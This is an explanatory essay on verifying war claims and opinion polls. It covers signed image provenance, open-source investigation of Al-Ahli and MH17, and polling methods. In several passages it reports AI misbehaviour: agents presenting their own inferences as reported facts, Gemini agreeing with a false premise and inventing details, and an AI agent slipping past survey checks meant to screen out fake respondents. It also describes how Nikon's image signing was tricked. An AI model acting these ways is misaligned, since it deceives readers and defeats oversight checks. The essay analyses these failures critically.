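An auditor would catch this error by asking whether each citation establishes the claim on its own, as Rasheed and colleagues' measure of provenance soundness does. However, that test would also reject both citations for the plane's rapid descent. The auditor needs to read the cited posts together and write down what else must be true for the claim to follow. The claim about the plane follows only if both readings came from the same aircraft, which a flight number in each post could confirm. The claim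 about the officer follows only if nobody died before him, and neither post reports that. Unless the auditor finds another source showing that nobody did, the agent should write only that the officer was among the dead.

Hu and colleagues recommend that systems record which connections came from a source and which the agent added. In a report of fifty sentences, this would save an auditor a lot of searching. But an agent that mistakes its own inference for a reported fact will probably label it as one. The judge in their experiment also accepted most of the rumours, even though it could read the agents' explanations. So the auditor should work out the missing step from the sources rather than rely on the agent's label.

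Someone skilled at misleading with true statements can also leave out a report that would undermine the story. Suppose the agent reads that the brigade raised its flag in T, that the enemy commander was seen in another city that evening, and that a bakery near the town hall reopened the next morning. All three reports are true. The agent writes that the enemy has probably withdrawn, a reasonable conclusion from those reports. But the agent never saw a fourth report, that enemy soldiers were still checking papers two streets away.

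The auditor can find nothing wrong with the three citations or the cautious word "probably", and the log of what the agent read would look the same if the enemy really had gone. To discover the omission, the auditor has to ask what people in T would have seen if the enemy were still there, and then look for it.

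## Can authenticated images and open investigations settle what happened in a war?

A photograph of enemy soldiers checking papers in T would be good evidence that they are still there, if someone really took it there. AI image generators can now produce a convincing image of a checkpoint in seconds, so camera makers, software companies and news organisations want a way to show where a picture came from.

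The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard. It specifies a signed record, called Content Credentials, that is attached to a photo, video or document and describes its history. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations, which uses the standard with two of its professional cameras.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a photographer in T takes a picture of the checkpoint with one of these cameras. C2PA (2025) divides the record that the camera attaches into three components:

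- *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as the camera model and the time. Two are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, contains a hash of the picture, the same kind of fingerprint that protects an agent's log.
- The *claim* gathers the assertions together and connects them to the signer.
- The *claim signature* is a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

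The photographer's editor runs the file through a validator, which first confirms that the signature matches the record. It then checks that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a browser does when it opens a secure website. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the hard binding. If all three checks succeed, nobody has altered the picture or its record since someone with the signer's key signed them.

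The editor can't tell from this whether the picture gives a true impression of T. C2PA itself warns that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an outside review of the standard, notes that it was not designed to check facts.

If the six soldiers on the town hall roof had filmed their flag with a signing camera, the video would have passed verification, and every assertion in its record could have been accurate. If somebody reposts the checkpoint photo with a caption naming the wrong town, the hard binding still matches, because it covers the file and not the post around it. A publisher can add the caption to the record as an assertion, but the signature then shows only who vouched for the caption.

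Even the capture time may be wrong, because it comes from the camera's own clock, as Canon explains in a footnote to its announcement. An outside timestamping service can confirm that the file existed by a certain moment, which catches a photographer who claims to have taken a picture earlier than he did. But the service would miss someone who photographs the checkpoint on Monday with the camera's clock set forward to Thursday, then has the file timestamped on Thursday.

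### What a missing signature means

C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. The credentials are optional and anyone can remove them, so media can lack them for many innocent reasons. How much their absence should count against a picture depends on how many genuine pictures have them.

Suppose 2 per cent of genuine war photographs and 1 per cent of fakes carry valid credentials. Then 98 per cent of genuine photographs and 99 per cent of fakes lack them, so missing credentials tell a reader almost nothing. If the figures rise to 90 per cent of genuine photographs and 5 per cent of fakes, only 10 per cent of genuine photographs lack credentials, compared with 95 per cent of fakes. A reader who began at even odds should then be only about 10 per cent confident that a photograph without credentials is genuine.

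Wider use would therefore make signatures more informative, but it would disadvantage anyone in T who films a checkpoint on an old phone. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common. They warn that this could discredit genuine footage of atrocities filmed by people without access to signing tools.

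### The camera that signed a flying pug

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Nikon promoted it as a way for users to prove they had taken a photo with a Nikon camera. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains the method. Horshack copied a raw image from a camera without the signing function onto the memory card of one that had it. He then used the multiple exposure mode, which merges several images into one, to combine the foreign image with a neutral one, such as a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own.

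He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that this was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen.

The false information had entered before the signing, and Horshack never broke the cryptography. The signature was mathematically sound, like the hash chain on the modified aider.

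Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, but according to PetaPixel, cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The common validation tools could check for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. Horshack's images failed validation when he turned the check on, but an editor using the default settings would have accepted them.

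Even if the multiple exposure mode were fixed, someone could still use the simpler trick of photographing a very good screen with a signing camera. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* describes a Sony service that also checks whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject. This is a sensible defence against pictures of pictures, but it wouldn't detect a staged scene, such as soldiers raising a flag for show.

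### When an accurate label misleads

Young and colleagues work at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, so their doubts about the technology deserve some weight. They study signed provenance together with invisible watermarks and soft-hash fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture that software can detect. A soft-hash fingerprint is a hash that stays the same after small edits, so it can match a picture to a database of known ones.

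They list 60 combinations of results that these three methods could return for one file. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one somebody signed and that its record is unchanged. In all 20, either the signed record is present and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored signed record whose hash matches. A soft-hash match never justifies high confidence by itself.

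This analysis assumes that a company both creates and signs the picture on well-protected servers, which is possible for an image generator but not for a camera in T. Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible with a conventional offline camera, because its owner has every opportunity to tamper with it. The technology can therefore establish the origin of an AI-generated picture of a checkpoint with more confidence than the origin of a real photograph of one. Young and colleagues recommend building secure hardware into cameras, and C2PA has begun recording a security level in each signer's certificate.

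They also describe "reversal attacks", which make real pictures look fake and fake ones look real. Suppose a propagandist takes the genuine checkpoint photo and uses an AI tool to erase a cigarette end from the pavement. The tool signs the new file and accurately records that AI modified it. If a website displays only "modified with AI", many people will conclude that the soldiers are fake too. A better display would outline the edited patch of pavement and show the original, so readers could judge whether the edit mattered.

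In the opposite attack, someone generates a fake image of a checkpoint, strips out its credentials and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A validator can reject the image only if someone has discovered and reported the theft. Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers, including states, could defeat all three methods, and states are among those with the most to gain from faking war pictures.

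### Authentic documents with false contents

Archivists and historians have long separated a document's authenticity from its accuracy. A genuine medieval charter, for example, could contain a lie about who had owned a field. In 1681 the French monk Jean Mabillon founded the discipline of diplomatics when he published rules for using script, seals and formulas to tell genuine charters from forged ones.

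The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, who applied diplomatics to modern records from the late 1980s, distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A record is legally authentic if a public authority guarantees it is genuine. It is diplomatically authentic if the right person made it in the form customary at that time and place. It is historically authentic if the events it describes happened. A registrar who issues a correctly signed and stamped certificate for a birth that never took place has produced a record that is legally and diplomatically authentic but not historically authentic. The ministry's statement about T is the same sort of record.

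C2PA uses "authenticity" for facts that software can verify as free from tampering, which is narrower than any of Duranti's three senses of the word. Anyone who takes "authentic" on a photo to mean that the event happened is using Duranti's third sense instead of C2PA's.

In their 1898 manual of historical method, the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out what to do after establishing that a document is genuine. The historian should ask what its author meant, whether they had reason to lie, and whether they could have observed what the document reports. Even then, Langlois and Seignobos thought a single statement could rarely establish a fact, so the historian should look for independent observations that agree.

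### Where and when somebody filmed a video

*Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes how open-source investigators use publicly available digital material, such as footage, to investigate events and verify claims, especially where distance, danger or official secrecy keeps reporters away.

Investigators usually begin with geolocation, which means finding where the camera was. Suppose a video shows a church spire exactly behind the corner of a water tower. The investigator finds both on a satellite image and draws a line through them. The camera must have been somewhere on that line. Another pair of landmarks gives a second line, and the camera was where the two cross.

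Dating a video is a matter of narrowing a range. Nobody can have filmed it after it first appeared online, or before the newest thing in it, such as a shell hole that is absent from Monday's satellite image. Shadows can then give the time of day. The sun's height above the horizon, $\alpha$, follows from the height of an object and the length of its shadow, and it also depends on the latitude $\varphi$, the date and the time:

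$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\text{height}}{\text{shadow length}} \qquad\qquad \sin\alpha = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

Here $\delta$ is how far north or south of the equator the sun is on that date, and $H$ is how far it has turned from its noon position, at 15 degrees an hour. If a 4-metre lamp post in T casts a 5.7-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 35 degrees above the horizon. At latitude 48 degrees on 20 March, when $\delta$ is about zero, $H$ is 31 degrees, which puts the time about two hours and four minutes from solar noon. The direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. But the sun follows almost the same path in late September, so the shadow can't show whether it was March or September.

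The size of a crater, together with the hardness of the ground, limits how much explosive could have made it. A shell that arrives at an angle tends to throw its fragments in a lopsided pattern, which may indicate where it came from. Direction is harder to determine than size, particularly from photographs taken after people have walked over or cleared the site.

To be useful in court, the footage also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held it and what they did with it. The best-known standard is the Berkeley Protocol, which the United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, issued in 2020. It divides an investigation into searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. An investigator who collects a video should save its web address, the page's source code, the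 file itself, the time and the collector's name, and compute a hash of the file so others can confirm it hasn't changed.

This protects the video from the moment of download, but doesn't establish what happened to it between the camera and the website. To find that out, the investigator has to trace the person who filmed it, unless the file still carries Content Credentials from the camera.

### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

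Shortly before 7 p.m. on 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people in the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, blamed an Israeli air strike. It reported about 500 deaths and later revised the figure to 471. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The New York Times and other outlets led with the Palestinian account. The Times's editors later conceded that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims.

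Investigators' firmest finding came from the crater. Within a day, the investigative group Bellingcat had found it in photographs and located it in the hospital's car park. It was only about a metre across, far smaller than the craters left by the large bombs that Israeli aircraft usually drop. Its size counted strongly against the original account of a heavy air strike, but not against every smaller weapon Israel has.

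Video seemed to show what had caused the explosion at the hospital. Al Jazeera's live broadcast had captured a bright object rising over Gaza and bursting apart moments earlier. The Associated Press and CNN each concluded within days that a rocket from Gaza had probably broken up in the air and that part of it had hit the hospital. Israeli and American officials cited the same footage.

On 24 October the New York Times compared the broadcast with videos from other positions and traced the object to a launch point inside Israel. It had exploded about two miles from the hospital and was probably an Israeli interceptor unrelated to the deaths. The Washington Post also concluded that the object had come from Israel. In November the Associated Press published a new analysis that ruled out the video as evidence, though it still considered a stray rocket from Gaza the most likely cause.

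The broadcast was authentic, and investigators had correctly identified the hospital and the time. But they had linked two real events without establishing that they were connected, as the AI agents did when they misread the Charlie Hebdo posts. The news organisations' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because they had relied partly on the same few seconds of video. But they had shown which clips they used and how they interpreted them, so other journalists could find the error within a week.

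Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that the marks around the crater pointed north-east, towards Israeli positions, but experts consulted by news organisations disagreed among themselves about the projectile's direction. In 2024 Forensic Architecture published further work disputing the evidence for a misfired rocket.

Human Rights Watch published its findings in November 2023 after examining photographs, videos and satellite images and interviewing witnesses and specialists. It concluded that the evidence pointed to a rocket-propelled weapon of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for further investigation to determine who launched the weapon. It also questioned the figure of 471 deaths, which was high compared with the number of injured and the visible damage. American intelligence agencies had estimated between 100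 and 300 deaths.

Identifiable remains of the weapon might have settled much of the argument, but nobody has publicly produced any. Hamas controlled the site, and one of its officials told the New York Times that nothing of the missile was left. The main investigations agree on the place, the time and the small crater, and those that re-examined the Al Jazeera footage agree that it doesn't show the cause. Most published assessments favour a misfired rocket, but the evidence against a heavy bomb is much stronger than the evidence for any particular launcher.

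### Which claims open evidence can reach

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 with 298 people on board. Bellingcat used photographs and videos that local people had taken to trace a Buk missile launcher across territory held by Russian-backed separatists, and matched its dents and markings to those of a launcher from a Russian brigade. An official team of investigators from five countries, which also had wreckage, witnesses and intercepted telephone calls, later reached the same conclusion.

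In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, for helping to obtain and deploy the launcher. The court assumed that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft, and did not establish who had ordered them to fire. In February 2023 the official investigators said there were "strong indications" that Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the weapon, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else.

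| Question | Al-Ahli hospital | Flight MH17 |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | The hospital car park | A launch from farmland near Pervomaiskyi |
| When? | Shortly before 7 p.m. | About 4.20 p.m. |
| What weapon? | Not a heavy bomb, and probably a rocket | A Buk missile |
| Who was responsible? | Disputed | A court convicted three men, but nobody has publicly identified the crew |
| What did they intend, and on whose order? | Unknown | Probably to hit a military aircraft, on an unknown person's order |

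Open evidence becomes scarcer further down the table because cameras record where things are, while people give orders in conversations and documents that they keep secret. Responsibility is harder to establish than location but easier than orders. Investigators can sometimes establish it when only one side has a distinctive weapon, or when many people film the weapon on the road. This is harder when both sides could have fired something similar and one of them controls the site.

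Investigators can sometimes infer intention from a pattern of strikes. One shell on a clinic in T could be an accident, but if the same battery hits five clearly marked clinics in a week and nothing around them, an accident is hard to believe. Investigators can establish such a pattern from public footage, although it won't show who gave the order.

A single sentence about an attack often combines claims about what happened, who did it and whether it was deliberate. An agent might write that "Brigade B deliberately shelled the clinic in T on Monday" when investigators have used three videos to confirm only the place, the day and the shell. A reader who sees three good citations could easily assume they also prove that Brigade B fired the shell and meant to hit the clinic.

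### Evidence that only governments have seen

Governments often fill these gaps with intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect. After the Al-Ahli explosion, the United States said that overhead imagery, intercepts and open sources indicated that Israel was not responsible. French, Canadian and British officials also judged that a projectile from within Gaza was the more likely cause. The French explained some of their reasoning about the crater, but none of the four governments released all of its evidence. An auditor can check whether an agent reported these assessments and their confidence levels correctly, but cannot check whether the intercepts support them.

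Outsiders also can't easily tell how independent four such assessments are. Allies share intelligence, so the assessments might rest on four sets of intercepts or on only one, a problem that also arose with Curveball.

A government can help by releasing some of the evidence, but it chooses what to release. Israel published a recording in which two men, whom it identified as Hamas members, appeared to discuss a misfired rocket. Earshot, an organisation that analyses sound, examined the recording for Channel 4 News and found that somebody had recorded the two voices on separate channels and edited them together. Earshot did not conclude that the conversation was fake, but it did not consider the recording credible evidence. The original interception might have settled the question, but releasing it could also have revealed how Israel intercepts its enemies' communications.

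One compromise is to let someone trustworthy see the secret material. In the MH17 case, the United States gave investigators a written account of what it knew about the launch. It did not publish the underlying data but let a Dutch prosecutor with security clearance examine it. The public then had to trust the prosecutor as well as the American agencies. This was an improvement because the prosecutor had less to lose by finding a mistake.

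Readers can also consider how earlier claims of the same kind turned out. American officials were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. In the winter of 2021–22 they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, withheld most of their evidence, and were right. The Ukraine warning was easier to judge because everyone could soon see whether Russia had invaded. A secret assessment of who fired one rocket in 2023 may never be tested this way.

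### Synthetic video since 2025

Geolocation used to show where an event had supposedly happened and also make the footage more credible, because a convincing view of a real street was very hard to fake. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, argues that the second benefit is disappearing.

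During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in the north of Tehran. Fact-checkers matched the buildings, compared the footage with other videos and declared it genuine. Specialists in AI detection found odd blurring and thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The experts never resolved the disagreement. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but the footage could still be fake. In the same war, major international newsrooms verified a video that Israel had released of its strike on Evin prison, but WITNESS counts that video among the convincing fabrications.

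AI generators still have difficulty recreating a real place in enough detail to pass a careful check. But someone who adds soldiers or an explosion to real footage, as in the altered flag videos from Ukraine, doesn't need to recreate the place. The more often such fakes pass a location check, the less a match should raise confidence that a video is genuine.

Some investigators have started to use chatbots to speed up their work, which introduces new errors. WITNESS staff generated a video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested which crossings it might show but did not detect that it was artificial. They also tested Gemini with a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, which it identified correctly when asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and made up supporting details. Its answer depended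 on the wording of the question, unlike a landmark comparison, which gives the same result to anyone who repeats it properly.

Software that detects AI-generated media can help, though less than its accuracy figures suggest. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are right roughly 95 per cent of the time on media from known generators when nobody is trying to evade detection. Suppose an investigator runs such a detector on 2,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and it misclassifies 5 per cent of both the real and the fake ones. It will flag 95 of the fakes and also 95 of the 1,900 real videos, so half of its alarms will be false. It will also pass five fakes as real, and people may trust those more because a good detector passed them. Tests of off-the-shelf detectors have found much lower accuracy, and determined attackers can reduce it further.

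Investigators therefore have more reason to look for evidence that a forger would have had to fake separately. For a video of the checkpoint in T, they could ask for the original file and speak to the person who filmed it. They could also look for footage from the opposite pavement and check whether the same lorry passes in both videos at the same second. A forger can make two matching videos, but it would be much harder to make a stranger's dashboard camera footage or a satellite image match them too.

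## Can open data and methods settle what the public thinks?

An agent that writes "Half the people of T support Brigade B" will probably cite a poll, because opinions can't be filmed. Polls are a good test of openness because pollsters have much less to hide than armies do. They can publish the questionnaire, the method and every anonymized answer, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### From answers to a percentage

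Suppose a pollster phones people from T after the fighting and interviews 800 of them, 600 who stayed and 200 who fled. Of those who stayed, 360 (60 per cent) support the brigade, as do 40 (20 per cent) of those who fled. Overall support is therefore 400 out of 800, or 50 per cent.

But half of T's adults fled, and they make up only a quarter of the sample. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. The estimate is

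$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ supports the brigade and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. A weight of 2 for each person who fled and 2/3 for each person who stayed makes the two groups count equally. Support for the brigade drops to 40 per cent.

A poll about an election also needs a likely-voter model, a rule for estimating who will vote. Suppose T is about to elect a mayor, and everyone who supports the brigade backs its candidate. If 80 per cent of those who stayed will vote but 30 per cent of those who fled, the candidate can expect 49 per cent of the vote. A pollster who takes "the people of T" to mean those still living there would report 60 per cent support for the brigade. Pollsters can therefore get 40, 49, 50 or 60 per cent from the same 800 interviews without making a mistake.

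The wording of the question matters at least as much. In 1987 the survey researcher Tom Smith compared American surveys about public spending. Support for spending more was about 40 percentage points higher when the question mentioned assistance to the poor than when it mentioned welfare.

Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't, and few people answer now. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, reports that the response rate for Pew Research Center telephone polls fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. Even the most rigorous surveys now get between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent. At such low rates, a small difference in how often each side answers has a large effect on the result. If a town is evenly split, and 2.2 per cent of the brigade's supporters answer the phone but only 1.8 per cent of its opponents do, a poll will show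 55 per cent support.

The 2020 American National Election Study, an academic survey, overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump even though 36.7 per cent of the people it approached responded. Its weighted estimate put Biden 11.2 points ahead, but he won by 4.5. The researchers found that Trump's supporters had been less likely to respond than otherwise similar people. Publishing every interview could not have revealed this, because the missing people were never interviewed.

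### What pollsters have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a scheme for pollsters who promise to publish their methods. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve things they have to reveal with their results. For the poll of T, these would include:

- who carried out the poll and who paid for it;
- the exact question, and anything before it that might have influenced the answers;
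- whether "the people of T" included those who fled;
- how the pollster found the people interviewed, and when the interviews took place;
- the variables used for weighting, and the source of the population figures;
- the checks for bots and for people who answered twice;
- any use of AI to collect or process the answers.

A reader could use the twelve items to work out why the poll shows 40 per cent and not 60, and to see if the defence ministry had paid for it. But the items don't include the individual answers, so the reader can't always test how a different weighting would have changed the result.

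AAPOR makes no judgement about the "quality or rigor" of the methods that members of its *Transparency Initiative* disclose. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) also forbids AAPOR members to cite their adherence to the code as evidence of competence.

Pollsters that are open about their data and methods may still be more accurate. Morris describes an analysis of the 2024 presidential election by Peter Enns and colleagues. Polls of people who had volunteered for online panels or similar sources missed the gap between Trump and Kamala Harris by 4.1 points on average. Among pollsters of this kind that belonged to the Transparency Initiative or filed their data with an archive, the average error was 2.3 points. Polls that selected people at random missed by 3.3 points.

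This fits the idea that people work more carefully when they expect scrutiny. It also fits a simpler explanation, that careful pollsters are more willing to show their work. If so, making careless pollsters publish more would not improve their results. Enns works for Verasight, an online polling company that conducts Morris's own polls, so both men have an interest in the finding.

### One set of interviews, five results

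*How four pollsters, and The Upshot, interpreted 867 poll responses* (The New York Times, 2016) tested how much a pollster's choices matter. The newspaper and Siena College had interviewed 867 likely Florida voters and found Hillary Clinton one point ahead of Trump. The newspaper then gave the raw data to four other teams and asked each to estimate the result.

| Team | Who counts as a likely voter | What the team adjusted the sample to match | Result |
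|---|---|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Everyone except the 7 per cent who said they were unlikely to vote | Voter records, including party registration | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | People who said they were "almost certain" to vote | Census-based estimates of registered voters | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | People with a record of voting | Voter records, including party registration | Clinton +1 |
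| New York Times and Siena | Similar to Ruffini | Similar to Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | People with a record of voting | A statistical model of the whole electorate | Trump +1 |

The results span five points and differ on who was winning. Chance differences in whom the interviewers reached can't explain the spread, because every team used the same interviews. The New York Times considered all the choices defensible. Teams that relied on voting records generally got results more favorable to Trump than teams that relied on what people said they would do.

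Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, argues that the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the standard deviation of the five leads is about 2 points, or about 1 point on either candidate's share. He has a fair point about the size of the differences, but in a close state one or two points decide who is ahead. Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, but this doesn't show that Gelman's team was right, since voters could have changed their minds in the seven weeks between the poll and the election.

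Even with all the methods published, it is hard to say exactly why the results differed. Gelman attributes his team's result mainly to adjusting for party registration, because the sample contained more registered Democrats than expected. But according to the New York Times, both Ruffini and Omero's team also adjusted for party registration, and Omero's team had the best result for Clinton. Party registration must therefore have interacted with other choices, such as who counted as a likely voter.

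Ten years later Morris did a similar exercise on his own polls, which ask Americans whether they will vote for Democrats or Republicans in Congress. He had published an average Democratic lead of 7.1 points. Changing only how he weighted respondents by party raised the lead to 7.9, 8.7 or 9.2 points, and he regards all four figures as defensible.

### Checking polls against elections

Polls of voting intentions can eventually be checked against an election result. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls, all from the last three weeks of the campaign, with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 percentage points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight), about twice what most of the published margins of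 error implied.

The usual margin of error covers only chance variation in whom the interviewers reach. For a poll of 800 people, it is about 3.5 points either way. If the margin is calculated correctly and nothing else goes wrong, polls should fall within it 95 per cent of the time. In practice, 73 per cent of Senate polls, 74 per cent of polls for governors' races and 88 per cent of presidential polls did. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, finds that about 23 per cent of 10,443 polls between 1998 and 2025 missed by more than the margin, compared with an expected 5 per cent.

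Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found that polls of the same election tend to be wrong in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Suppose each poll has a typical error of 3 points of its own plus a 2-point error that it shares with the others. The typical error of an average of $k$ polls is then

$$\sqrt{2^2+\frac{3^2}{k}}$$

which is 3.6 points for one poll, 2.2 for ten and still 2.0 for a thousand. The pollsters haven't copied each other, but they have trouble reaching the same people and use similar rules for deciding who will vote. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, like that of the three reporters who saw the same flag.

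Open data can help find the cause of a polling error after an election exposes it. In August 2026, Francesca Hong lost a Democratic primary in Wisconsin by about 1 point after leading the polling average by 20. Morris obtained the individual answers from one pollster, whose raw figures were off by about 24 points. He reduced the error to about 10 points by weighting the answers to match the people who usually vote in August primaries. He already knew the result, which makes choosing good weights much easier, but he could show that much of the error came from how the pollster had counted people rather than whom it had interviewed.

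The result used to check a poll still has to match what the poll measured. In 2016, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times gave one man up to 300 times as much weight as the least-weighted respondent. As Scientific American reported, many people who average polls dropped this one or gave it less weight, and after Trump won it looked like the most accurate of all. But it was a national poll that had Trump about 3 points ahead, and Clinton won the national vote by 2, so it missed the margin by about 5 points.

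### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

If published methods are enough to explain why results differ, a list of every choice that researchers made should be enough to predict their results. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 161 researchers in 73 teams. Each team received the same international survey data and hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care.

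The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data. About a quarter of the numerical estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were not clearly different from zero.

Breznau and colleagues read the teams' code and identified 107 choices that at least three teams had made. The choices about research design explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in the numerical results. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2 per cent.

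This limits what disclosure can do, though less than those percentages suggest. Anyone who runs a team's code can still reproduce its result, then change one line and see how the result changes. But nobody could predict the result from a list of the team's choices, probably because the effect of each choice depends on many others. A list like AAPOR's is therefore a poor substitute for the data and code.

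A later reanalysis of the same experiment shows why open data is useful. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, concluded that pro-immigration teams had found more favourable effects than anti-immigration teams. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers and then found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the conclusion. They argue that the association depends on this error. If Borjas and Breznau had published only a description of their method, the error would probably have gone unnoticed.

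### Opinions about a law that never existed

No election will show whether 40 per cent of the people of T support the brigade. A pollster with a good election record may deserve some trust on other subjects, but that record is mostly evidence of skill at reaching voters and predicting turnout. It is not evidence that people had an opinion before the pollster asked.

In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published an experiment in which interviewers asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. The act did not exist, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43 per cent took a side. Even more people took a side when interviewers added that President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress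 wanted to repeal the act.

An audit of these polls would find real interviews, accurate records and correct percentages. Disclosure would help here, because anyone who read the question could look up the act and find that it didn't exist. It would help much less with a real but obscure law. Some respondents would have thought about the law for years and others would have formed an opinion only when asked, but their answers would look identical in the data.

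Bishop and colleagues thought that people who invented opinions about the Public Affairs Act fell back on general attitudes, such as how much they trusted the government. The answers may therefore have measured those attitudes, but not what people thought of the Act.

### Bourdieu's objection and the pollsters' reply

In "Public opinion does not exist", a lecture published in 1973, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that opinion polls rest on three doubtful assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

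Bourdieu's best evidence was about which questions pollsters chose to ask. French pollsters had asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and May 1968, when student protests nearly brought down the government. In the next few years, they asked more than 200. Bourdieu concluded that the questions reflected what worried politicians, who were among the people paying for polls.

He also objected to leaving out people who don't answer. Suppose 30 people in T approve of the brigade's plan for the water supply, 20 disapprove and 50 have no idea. A pollster who drops the last group can report that 60 per cent approve, although only 30 per cent do.

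Disclosure deals well with the missing 50, because a reader who knows how many people had no opinion can recalculate the figure. But it doesn't reveal the questions nobody paid to ask. A fully open archive of polls from T might contain ten questions about the brigade and none about whether residents would prefer both armies to leave.

The French political scientist Alain Lancelot replied that elections make the same assumptions. Everyone may vote, every vote counts equally and someone else chooses the candidates, but few people conclude that election results don't exist. This is a good reply to the complaint about equal weight, but it is less convincing on whether the opinions exist before the poll. A vote helps decide who governs even if the voter chose at random, whereas a poll is supposed to measure opinions people already hold.

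Morris argues that without polls, politicians would hear mainly from people on social media and from the loudest factions. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that Americans' collective opinions on policy were mostly stable over fifty years, and usually changed for understandable reasons such as wars and recessions. This pattern would be surprising if pollsters were creating the opinions by asking about them.

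Bourdieu argued that public opinion doesn't exist in the form that pollsters claim, which is a weaker claim than his title makes. The problem matters more for some questions than others, and pollsters can partly test for it by wording the same question in several ways. If about 40 per cent of the people of T support the brigade under five different wordings, the wording probably didn't create the result. If the figure ranges from 20 to 60 per cent, there may be no single opinion to report. But even a stable answer can be false, because residents who are afraid of the soldiers outside may give the same safe reply to all five questions.

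### Respondents who are not people

All of this assumes that the respondents are people. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment with an AI agent that fills in online surveys. The agent passed nearly all the checks that researchers commonly use to exclude careless or fake respondents, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. In an abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". A small number of fake answers could change a close result. If 408 of 800 people polled prefer one candidate and 392 the other, adding 17 fake answers for the second candidate would reverse the lead.

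Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he had overstated the case and confused separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's experiment rejected the reply.

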